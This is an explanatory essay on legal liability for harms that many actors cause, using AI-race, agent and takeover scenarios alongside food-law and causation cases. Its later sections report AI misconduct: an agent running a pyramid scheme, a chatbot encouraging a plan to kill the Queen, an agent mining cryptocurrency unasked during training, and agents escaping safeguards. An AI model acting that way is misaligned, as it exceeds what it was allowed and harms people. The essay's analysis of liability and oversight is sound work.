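# Legal liability for harms that many actors cause and no one intends

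## How many actors can cause a harm that none of them intends

Legal liability is responsibility under the law for a harm, and it can mean going to prison, paying damages or obeying an order. In the simplest case, one driver runs a red light and hits one pedestrian, and the court knows whose conduct to examine. But many of the largest harms, such as an oil well blowout or the collapse of a banking system, result from small acts by hundreds of people, most of whom were doing their jobs and none of whom wanted the result.

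When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the many-hands problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them.

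Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, rejects both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming only the organisation. A leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and the gesture tends to end the search for anyone else responsible. If only the organisation is blamed, either all its members are equally guilty or all go free, whatever each of them did, and individual members still bear much of the burden.

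In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) would rather hold individuals responsible more strictly, using two ordinary conditions. The person's act or omission must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying these conditions mainly means rejecting bad excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an organisation, where people are interchangeable. But accepting it would excuse everyone in turn, leaving nobody responsible for something that people plainly did. Ignorance is also a weak excuse. An oil executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure, because any competent executive knows that crews under pressure to finish fast will cut corners. And "I had no choice" usually means only that the speaker did not choose the options. Perhaps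 regulators had to permit deep-water drilling, but they could still have insisted that the companies spend more on safety.

Even so, Thompson concedes that after everyone has received the blame they earned, the harm is still larger than all the individual faults put together. Philip Pettit had argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) replies to both that such conclusions are too quick and arise from the method used to reach them. The dispute matters less to a court than it first appears, since the size of a loss may not match the degree of fault even when only one person acts. A driver who looks away for a second is equally careless whether the car dents a fence or kills a child.

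For the remainder, Thompson proposes a remedy aimed at preventing future harm. After a disaster, an independent body should separate personal errors from structural defects, and someone should then appoint named overseers with a duty to monitor the structure and repair it. If it fails again, everyone will know who was responsible for it. Thompson admits the irony that this adds to the number of people involved. The remedy also requires an organisation in which someone has the power to appoint overseers, and such an organisation does not always exist.

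### Four cases that look alike

The claim that "nobody is to blame, the system failed" can be true, or it can be an excuse. People make it in at least four quite different situations.

In some cases, somebody knew about the harm or even intended it, but the number of people involved hides this. This is a problem of evidence, and a determined investigator can solve it. But an investigation can easily stop short, as the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks did. It declined to judge any individual official and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination". One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson notes that this was a political calculation, which leaves open whether particular officials were at fault.

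When many actors contribute to a harm, one can also become a scapegoat for the others. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, discuss the automated Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had certainly been negligent, and pleaded guilty to endangerment. But only the driver was held criminally liable, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving division despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues also warn that a company may point to the complexity and independence of its AI system as if its duties could pass to the machine. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, so legal duties cannot pass to it.

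A second situation is a failure spread through one organisation. No individual carries the whole fault, however good the evidence, but the organisation has a chain of command, records and money. The Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010 comes close to this type, although BP was one of several companies that had a part in it. The explosion killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission on the spill traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes. Thompson advises describing the outcome narrowly. Although nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm", particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

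Harm can also come from the interaction of a few firms with no common boss. On May 6, 2010, the leading US stock indices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded within half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites the official finding that one very large sell order, followed by sales by high-frequency trading programs, triggered the fall. Each program may have been doing what its owner had built it to do. Interacting AI agents could cause more harm of this kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors which are acceptable in one agent can compound in a network of agents, and it lists legal liability for harms that no single AI system causes as an unsettled question. Still, an investigator can list the participants in such an event and reconstruct who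 did what, and in what order.

The remaining cause is competition among many actors, which can do harm without any collision or mistake. Everyone responds to the same pressure, and whoever holds back loses ground to someone who doesn't. The old example is fishing boats that empty a bay. Each boat may land a legal catch, and if one skipper stays in port, the others take the fish. Better evidence would not help, because nothing is hidden. Thompson's overseer would not help much either, since only a government could appoint one, and one government may not be enough if the boats come from several countries.

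Blaming competition for harm that a hidden culprit caused lets a guilty person go, while blaming a culprit for harm that competition caused punishes someone more or less at random and leaves the competitive pressure in place. The two cases can also occur together. A company caught in a race may lie about its safety tests, and the race is no defence to the lie.

### The unplanned loss of control

The most ambitious claim about harm from competition is that people could lose their influence over economies and states as both run increasingly on AI, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A plainer name for gradual disempowerment is unplanned loss of control, which means that humans lose influence over economies, states or AI systems through competition and delegation, without anyone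 having planned it.

A firm finds that AI does some job better or more cheaply than its staff, so it switches to AI. A rival that keeps its staff has higher costs and loses customers, so it switches too. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. These ordinary decisions can leave fewer humans in charge even if nobody wants that.

People then lose more than wages. As long as employers and states need human labour, they have a practical reason, apart from any moral one, to keep people reasonably content. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' work has little incentive to give them representation. Citizens may keep the legal right to vote, but the state has one less reason to respect it.

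Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses then spread, because economic power shapes both political decisions and cultural narratives, while cultural change alters how people vote and spend. AI could also give states far more influence over what their citizens believe, making it harder for those citizens to organise against the trend. The result would be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. It might even be extinction, because keeping humanity flourishing takes a great deal of the world's resources, and by then other uses would compete for them. They think that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan that would.

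The gradual loss of control gives a lawyer little on which to base a claim. Chin classifies it as unintentional, involving many agents and following no single line of cause and effect, whereas a sudden AI takeover involves one agent and a fairly direct path. It starts with AI that is good at many tasks, which nearly everyone wants, so there is no obvious early point at which to intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In that sense, people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

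### What the critics dispute

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a largely sympathetic critic's self-described rough notes, accepts much of the mechanism but disputes where it leads. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from those of the people they serve) or end with power concentrated among some humans, which is bad but does not disempower everyone. On this view, wages may disappear, but people who own capital will still collect income from it, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. AI may produce most of the culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume. The critic doubts that the few dozen people who run the dominant governments and AI companies would compete themselves out of power, because they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to strike a deal. The critic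 also notes that a slow process leaves time to notice it and respond, and guesses that all humans losing power despite technical alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Defenders of the thesis answer that property and taxation both depend on a state willing to enforce them, and the state's loyalty is one of the things in doubt. They add that consumers are a weak check on culture because culture largely determines what they want. They also argue that formal power can outlast real power. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how they spend the money. Sceptics have a good reply to this example. They point out that little about the decline of royal power was gradual, since English and French kings lost it through rebellion and beheadings.

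The two sides disagree mainly about how strong the pressure to compete would be relative to the self-interest of the people at the top, and neither has measured it. The critic asks for concrete cases in which competition would drive leaders to give up their own position, and the defenders mostly answer with analogies. The disagreement matters for the law. If power ends up in a few hands, ordinary legal tools can be applied to the named people who own the assets, sit on the boards and sign the orders, though growing rich and influential by lawful means is no offence. If everyone loses, there may be no such people.

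*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) also argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the active force and people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback loops that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the harm. There are many historical examples of such resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have more recently bargained and struck over AI. Events are also unlikely to take the same course everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. These are fair points against any claim that the outcome is inevitable, but they are weaker as reassurance. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold a revolt in check.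 A country that slows down also lets its rivals get ahead, and the scenario began with that same competitive pressure.

### Five firms and a choice

In a simple example, five AI firms are each about to release a new system. Each must decide, without talking to the others, whether to test its system fully or to hurry. A firm that hurries gains 4 (say, in millions of dollars of earlier sales), whatever the others do. The public suffers a harm of 100 if at least three firms hurry, and none otherwise.

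Hurrying brings each firm 4, whether the other four test fully or hurry too, so all five hurry. Together they gain 20 and the public loses 100. Nobody lied, made an agreement or wanted the harm. Two of the firms could have hurried safely, but no firm has a reason to be one of the three that hold back.

Real firms differ somewhat from those in this example, because their managers live among the public they endanger and a disaster can ruin a company's reputation. Five is also a small number for competition among many, chosen to keep the arithmetic short. The important point is that all five firms face the same pressure, and if any one resisted it, the other four would have exactly the same reasons as before.

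### What each authority has to show

Suppose the harm has happened and people want the law to respond. Much depends on who brings the case.

A prosecutor acts for the public and asks a court to punish. Porter and colleagues explain that in common-law countries such as England and the United States, the prosecutor must generally prove that the defendant committed the prohibited conduct and did so with the required state of mind. This mental element, called mens rea, may be purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence, depending on the crime, although some regulatory offences require none of these. If the crime involves causing a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant caused it. The prosecutor must prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt against a particular person or company.

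People who have suffered a loss and want another party to pay for it most commonly sue for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same role would have, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Usually the claimant only has to show that each of these is more likely than not. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant intended harm. Sometimes the defendant is liable without even having been careless, as when a defective product injures its buyer, or when an employer has to pay for a wrong that an employee committed.

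A sanctions authority, such as the US Treasury, freezes the assets of people and companies on a list, or forbids others to trade with them. It needs neither a conviction nor an injured claimant, and it can act on much less evidence than a criminal court would accept. But it must name a specific person or company and have grounds for thinking that they meet the criteria in the sanctions rules, for instance by having taken part in specified conduct.

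Sanctions resemble the wider field of regulatory law, in which officials set rules for a whole trade in advance, issue licences, and inspect and fine firms. A regulator normally has to show only that a firm broke a rule that applied to it.

These differences reflect three purposes: punishment, compensation and prevention. Punishment responds to blame, so it depends on what the defendant did and had in mind. Compensation moves the cost of a loss from the victim to someone else, and it can do so without blaming anyone, as when an insurance fund pays out. Prevention aims to stop harm before it happens. The purposes overlap, since the prospect of prison or a large bill also discourages people who expect to face it. But prevention does not require a culprit or a victim. A police officer can fine a driver for running a red light on an empty street.

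## Proving a guilty mind, and offences that do not require one

Most serious crimes require mens rea, or a guilty mind, which American law usually divides into four levels, from purpose down to negligence. The levels come from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Antill notes in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* that they now dominate American criminal law. Proof of a higher level also satisfies any lower one. If a statute doesn't say which level a crime requires, the code requires at least recklessness.

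The example here is the chief executive of one of the five AI firms that all hurry their releases. It assumes that the resulting harm includes deaths, because the criminal law has offences of causing death but no ordinary offence of leaving people with less influence over their economy or government.

### Four mental states and one executive

She would be acting purposely only if the deaths were her conscious object, but her object is to sell the product sooner. Her profit doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt, and she would be relieved if nobody did, so a charge that requires purpose fails.

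Under the code, a person knowingly causes a result if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. The executive may think that her system will probably work. Even if she expects all five firms to hurry and is sure that a disaster will follow, she may believe that it will follow whether or not she joins in. She is then certain that the harm will occur but not that her own conduct will cause it, so she does not have the knowledge the code requires.

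A charge of recklessness looks more promising, because the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant was certain her conduct would cause harm. A person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation. But the defence can dispute nearly every part of this definition.

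Whether the risk she adds is "substantial" depends on what she expects the other firms to do. In the five-firm example, her decision changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four firms hurry. If she thinks each rival is as likely to hurry as not, independently of the others, the chance of this is 37.5%. Hurrying then adds 37.5 to the expected public harm and gains her firm 4. If she thinks each rival is 90% likely to hurry, the chance falls to about 5% and the expected harm to about 5. At 95%, the expected harm is about 1.4, which is less than her firm gains. So the more careless she believes the industry is, the less risk she adds by joining it. A court could avoid this perverse result by counting contributions to a harm differently, but that is a question about causation, which changing the mental element alone won't settle.

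The risk must also be unjustifiable, because people may knowingly run large risks for a good enough reason. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the code's drafters, who give the example of a surgeon attempting a dangerous operation. An AI executive might point to the diseases that her product could help to cure. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, objects that developers can hardly claim to predict the benefits accurately while their lawyers say that the harms were impossible to predict. The defence is also weak because the public would have got the product anyway after full testing, so hurrying only made it arrive earlier.

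Negligence covers the executive who never noticed the risk but should have. The code still requires a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that supports a claim for damages. An obvious way to judge what is reasonable is to look at what other firms do, and in this case they hurry. Krook discusses an English rule from the *Bolam* case, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts. The practice must stand up to logical scrutiny, however, so carelessness doesn't become lawful just because a whole industry shares it. The code's wording supports the same conclusion, since it compares the defendant with a reasonable or law-abiding person and not with the average competitor. Jurors would still hear that every firm in the business did the same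 thing, and some would find it hard to call her conduct a gross departure from reasonable care.

### Why racing together is not complicity

A prosecutor who can't convict the executive for her own release might try to convict her as an accessory to the other four. English law lets a court convict an accessory as if she had committed the crime herself, and very little encouragement is enough. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal said that a man who hears of a plan to kill and answers "oh goody" has given enough encouragement. But an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and must know the essential facts that make it one. The executive puts pressure on her rivals to hurry by hurrying herself, but she doesn't intend them to, gains nothing when they do, and would probably prefer that they didn't.

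There must also be a crime for her to assist. If none of the five executives had the state of mind that the offence requires, a prosecutor can't establish it by combining their separate states of mind.

Conspiracy fails because it requires an agreement. Krook notes that the conspirators may have had minimal contact and that the crime need not take place, but people who made the same decision separately have not agreed to anything. Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that joint perpetrators at the International Criminal Court must similarly share a common plan, and that each one's contribution must be essential, meaning that the plan would collapse without it. The five firms have no common plan, and any one of them could withdraw without preventing the harm.

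### No intent is not no fault

Lack of intent is a good defence to a charge that requires purpose, but not to a charge of recklessness. Some executives would struggle to claim that the risk never occurred to them. Krook notes that the heads of several AI companies have publicly predicted that AI may end the world, and treats this as an admission of how grave the harm could be. Records of internal tests, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) might also show that the company knew of some of the dangers.

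Internal records are much better evidence than public warnings. The jury has to decide whether an executive disregarded the risk of the harm that actually happened, and a speech about extinction shows only that she worries about AI in general. The evidence is far more closely tied to a specific risk if her own staff reported that the system had helped testers plan an attack on a power grid and she released it unchanged. Treating public warnings as confessions would also discourage executives from giving them, since company lawyers would quickly advise against it.

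An executive may try to avoid knowing something, for instance by telling her staff not to send her the test results. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. So an executive who strongly suspects that the system failed its tests, and leaves the report unopened, knows in law that it failed. If she sincerely believed that the tests went well, even foolishly, she would not have known, although she might still be negligent. The rule also applies only to existing facts, so it can't be used to show that she knew a future disaster was practically certain. But proof that she knew about the failed tests would strongly help a prosecutor show that she consciously ran the risk.

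Competition explains why she ran the risk, but it doesn't remove this kind of fault and may even help to prove it. If she emails her staff that the product isn't ready but a rival is launching on Tuesday, the email is evidence of both her awareness of the risk and her motive for running it.

### Offences that need no guilty mind

Legislatures can also create strict liability offences, which require no proof of fault. The code allows this for the minor offences it calls violations, and for offences in other statutes if the legislature plainly wanted it. American food and drug law is a leading example, and it is directly relevant to the many-hands problem because it can hold the head of an organisation liable for an offence they took no part in.

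In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a company president although nobody had shown that he knew of the illegal shipments. His company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them, and some were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich. The Court reasoned that Congress had to place the hardship on someone, and had chosen people who could at least inform themselves about the rules rather than members of the public who could not protect themselves. The Court refused to define which employees had a "responsible share" in a violation and left that to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

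The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the duty in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and in March 1972 they found the problem reduced but not gone. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates and didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

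The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that managers with enough authority must look for violations, correct them and, above all, set up measures that prevent them. Park's job title alone would not have been enough to convict him. The earlier letter was admissible because it showed that he had reason to doubt his system of delegation. Justice Stewart, dissenting, accepted this duty of care, which he recognised as a negligence standard. He objected that the trial judge had never explained it to the jurors, and had in effect told them to find Park guilty if they thought him responsible.

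Delegation through many layers usually makes it harder to prove a case against the person at the top, but under food law that person is liable in large part because they have the power to delegate. Thompson's proposal to appoint named overseers after a disaster has a similar aim, but food law treats the people in charge as overseers from the start.

### Could competition make an executive powerless?

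The U.S. Supreme Court said that this duty does not require what is objectively impossible, so an officer may claim to have been powerless to prevent the violation. If the officer brings some evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it.

Courts have been reluctant to accept the defence that preventing a violation was impossible. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Company, Limited* (1976), birds were flying into a Hawaii warehouse and eating the rice. The company had tried various devices, and its lawyers said that materials for a wire cage had not yet arrived from the mainland. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument because the company had known about the birds since August 1971, wire cages were not new, and nobody had seriously considered one until the following spring. On the same day, in *United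 States v. Starr* (1976), the court upheld the conviction of an officer whose warehouse had filled with mice after someone ploughed the next field. A janitor had also ignored orders to clean up. The court thought both problems were foreseeable, and held that an officer must anticipate the failings of the people he delegates to. The president of a New York spice importer also failed with an impossibility defence in *United States v. Gel Spice*.

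None of these defendants blamed competition, but an AI executive might argue that a rival would have taken her customers if she had spent another six months on tests. In the Hawaiian case, the government argued that an officer is powerless only if even suspending the business activity would not have prevented the violation. The Ninth Circuit left that question open. On the government's reading, the executive has no defence, because she could have postponed the release. She would probably fail on the defendants' more generous reading too, which requires her to show only that the highest standard of foresight and vigilance could not have prevented the violation in time. She could have foreseen the competition, and full testing would only have cost money. She would have a better case if she had tried to delay the release and the board had overruled her, but then the board members would have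 had the power to prevent the violation.

An executive's liability depends largely on how the legislature defines the offence. If the offence is releasing a system without certain tests, each executive can comply whatever the other four do. But an executive charged with failing to prevent a disaster across the whole market has a real defence, because her restraint would have changed nothing once the other four had hurried. Park had to answer only for the state of Acme's own warehouses. A strict liability offence can deal with a race between firms if it is similarly limited to something each firm controls.

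### Deterrence against fairness

Such an offence could change the executive's calculation. Hurrying gains her firm 4, so if inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine must exceed 16 to make hurrying unprofitable on average. Park's fines would make no difference, but the possibility of prison might, since a company can pay its executive's fine but can't serve her sentence.

The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) shows how severely American courts will punish an offence that does not require a guilty mind. Jack DeCoster owned an Iowa egg company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Officials traced a salmonella outbreak to the company in 2010, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 56,000 Americans fell ill. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge fined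 each of them $100,000 and sentenced them to three months in prison, and the appeals court upheld the sentences.

Business groups had argued that the constitution's guarantee of due process rules out prison for a strict liability offence, and that the Supreme Court had approved only fines for officers convicted of one, according to a brief summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* (2015). After sentencing, the government announced that neither ignorance nor delegation would protect executives, according to the law firm Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*.

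Justice Murphy stated the fairness objection in his *Dotterweich* dissent, writing that guilt is personal and that a court should not lightly attribute it to someone who had no bad intention and didn't know of the wrong. The objection is serious, but it applies to fewer people than one might expect. Park had received a warning letter, the Hawaiian company had known about its birds for months, and the DeCosters had seen repeated positive tests in their barns and hens. The trial judge also found that the DeCosters knew their employees had deceived and bribed inspectors. The Eighth Circuit described their fault as negligence in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, and one judge wrote separately that the government must show negligence before a court may imprison an officer for a subordinate's acts. The objection is strongest for Dotterweich himself, because the prosecution offered no evidence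 that he had known anything.

The case for deterrence also has a gap, because the Supreme Court opinions rest it on what Congress wanted and how helpless consumers are, rather than on figures showing that warehouses became cleaner. Deterrence is also in tension with the constitutional limits. The Eighth Circuit accepted an offence without mens rea partly because the penalty was relatively small, and it contrasted the one-year maximum with a felony carrying up to two years, which another court had found too severe. If the profit from releasing an AI system early is enormous, a penalty small enough to impose without proof of fault may be too small to deter anyone. A legislature that wants longer sentences would have to require some fault, most obviously recklessness.

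### When an AI agent acts and no human has the intent

So far, a human has decided to take the risk. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can do things that would be crimes if a person did them. They can also hire people through freelance platforms. Krook describes a responsibility gap in which a crime appears to have taken place but the law can hold nobody responsible.

In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to help. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee this one, and the agent is not a legal person. The freelancers are guilty only if they knew enough about what they were doing. In another scenario, the user is anonymous. Investigators can't tell whether the agent followed instructions or departed from them, so they can't prove the user's intent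 or the developer's fault. The freelancers may be the only people they can identify, and Krook warns that this gives the authorities a strong incentive to find a way to charge them. The safety driver in the Uber case was in a similar position. In the last scenario, teams of agents, possibly from several companies, instruct one another. The user who started the chain may be too remote from the result to have intended or foreseen it.

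Criminal law has long treated a person who unknowingly carries out another's crime as an innocent agent, and held whoever set the crime in motion responsible. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife, because she did not know the apple was poisoned. If an AI agent devised the plan on its own, however, there may be no guilty human to hold responsible.

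Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen of England, and the chatbot called the plan very wise. Krook thinks that a human who had said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Chail was caught and sentenced, but nobody was held responsible for the chatbot's encouragement.

Krook expands the scenarios to five, adding a user who wants to commit a crime and a group of users. For each, Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker are liable, which makes 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one outcome and not liable in nine, and in the other ten liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. These numbers make the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario. The tally also counts parties rather than crimes, so it doesn't mean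 nearly half of such crimes would go unpunished.

The gap may also narrow as people learn how agents behave. Krook reports that an AI agent at Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked to. A developer who has read about such incidents and releases an agent without safeguards can't easily claim that misbehaviour was unforeseeable. But knowing that agents sometimes break rules is still very different from foreseeing a particular fraud.

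Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers that would cover systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. Krook models these on chemical pollution law, which can hold a company liable for a leak without proof of carelessness. Krook admits one difficulty with the proposal: users can still get around safeguards, even though developers have worked on resistance to adversarial attacks for over twenty years. A developer could object that the offence punishes a failure nobody knows how to avoid. Judging by the food cases, a prosecutor would answer that the developer could have chosen not to release the system.

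The proposal has a larger problem with harms that build up across many firms. A chemical leak comes from an identifiable plant, but removing the mens rea requirement would not help prosecutors establish whose AI system caused an economy to slip out of human control, or whether any single system did. The offence would work better for an event that investigators can trace to one developer, such as an AI agent escaping that developer's safeguards.

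International criminal law, which covers war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, is less flexible still. Negligence is generally not enough for war crimes, and the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires both intent and knowledge. Coco imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon then destroys a school. The general could be guilty under the approach of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. At the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would normally have to show that the general meant to hit civilians or knew that the weapon would hit them in the ordinary course of events.

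Coco also finds a gap in the rules on aiding crimes and supervising subordinates. A person can aid a crime only if someone commits it, and a fully autonomous machine can't commit one because it has no guilty mind. Commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates, but a weapon is not a subordinate. Some lawyers would treat a commander's failure to act as a separate offence, and Coco suggests that this could develop into a duty to take feasible precautions even when the danger comes from an AI system. The commander would then be in roughly Park's position, liable for poor supervision and not for what the machine did.

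## Proving causation when no single contribution decides the outcome

Courts usually test whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. If not, the act was a but-for cause. The test is easy to apply in the traffic case, because the pedestrian would have crossed safely if the driver had stopped at the red light.

The but-for test doesn't work for the five AI firms. The public loses 100 if at least three of them hurry, and all five did. If the first firm had not hurried, the other four would have, and the public would still have lost 100. The same is true of each of the others, so none of them is a but-for cause, although together they caused the loss. If only three had hurried, each would have been a but-for cause, because two are too few to cause the loss, so the test lets all five firms avoid liability only because two more were careless.

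*Causation in Tort Law* (1985), by the legal scholar Richard Wright, set out a test that avoids this result. An act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the harm. Firms A, B and C are together enough, but B and C alone are not, so A is a NESS cause even though D and E were hurrying too. Any three of the five firms are enough, so the same reasoning makes every firm a cause.

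### What courts do with each answer

If a court insists on but-for causation, each firm wins its own case and the public bears the whole loss. Criminal courts are the most likely to insist on it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and medical experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the dealer was not guilty of the more serious offence of supplying a drug from which death results. That offence requires but-for causation, at least where the drug supplied would not have been enough to kill by itself. One firm's haste is neither a but-for cause of the harm nor enough to cause it alone, so a prosecutor would probably lose for the same reason.

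Civil courts have been more flexible for a century. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), two fires merged and burned the claimant's property, and either would have destroyed it alone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made the railway pay for all the damage, although it was responsible for only one of the fires. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, which courts often follow but don't have to, goes further. In an example with the same structure as the five-firm one, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a cliff, when the weight of any two would push it over. Under the restatement, all three are causes.

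The claimant would still have to prove that hurrying was careless. If she did, and nobody could divide the harm into parts, a court could hold the firms jointly and severally liable. She could then collect the full 100 from whichever firm had the money, and that firm could ask the other four for 20 each. If two of them had gone bankrupt, the remaining firms, rather than the public, would bear the shortfall.

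The NESS test has the opposite weakness of counting too many people as causes. Suppose that smog becomes harmful at a million units of exhaust and a city produces two million. Every commuter then belongs to some set of commuters just large enough to make the smog harmful, so every commuter is a cause. The Restatement deals with this by excusing anyone whose contribution was trivial, but the test doesn't help courts decide which contributions are trivial.

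### How much one firm's restraint changes

Real AI companies have no known threshold, but forecasters have tried to estimate what one company's caution would achieve. In November 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

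Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees it differently. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a six-week delay may put a company behind its competitors while hardly changing when one of them first develops the technology they are all pursuing.

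The estimate doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic left the race. The company's research continues during the delay, which is one reason the effect is so small. A repeated delay has a larger effect. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures are forecasts from a single model, so a court should not treat them as measurements.

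Suppose a firm's rushed release brought a disaster forward by three days, from Friday to Tuesday. In law, a person who shoots a dying man dead has killed him, because the man would otherwise have lived a little longer. By the same reasoning, the firm caused Tuesday's disaster. Thompson's advice to describe an outcome narrowly therefore helps to establish causation, but it helps much less with compensation. If the same disaster was certain to happen on Friday, the firm can argue that it owes the public only for the three lost days.

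### When nobody can tell which defendant did it

Courts have eased the rules most for claimants who can't discover which of several careless people hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards their companion at the same moment, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both hunters were equally likely to have fired the pellet, so he could not show that either was more likely than not to have injured him. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters. Neither could prove that his shot had not caused the injury, so each was liable for all of the damage.

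That solution is harsh when there are 200 possible culprits. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother took in pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and after so many years she could not identify the one that supplied her mother. The same court let her sue companies that had together supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

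If her loss was $1 million, a company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000. That amount is almost certainly wrong in her case, because the company probably did not make her mother's pills. But if 1,000 daughters with equal losses all sued, the company would pay $300 million. Its pills probably injured about 300 of them, whose losses also total $300 million, so the errors in individual cases cancel out across the group. California later decided that no company had to pay more than its own share, so if the companies in court had sold only 90% of the drug, the claimant would recover only $900,000.

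The British equivalent is *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers had breathed in asbestos dust while working for several employers and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Doctors could not tell which employer's dust had caused the cancer. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. Four years later the court limited each employer's liability to a share of the damages, but within months Parliament reversed that decision for mesothelioma and made each employer liable for the full amount again. Judges and legislators had the same scientific evidence but disagreed about who should bear the loss if an employer had gone out of business.

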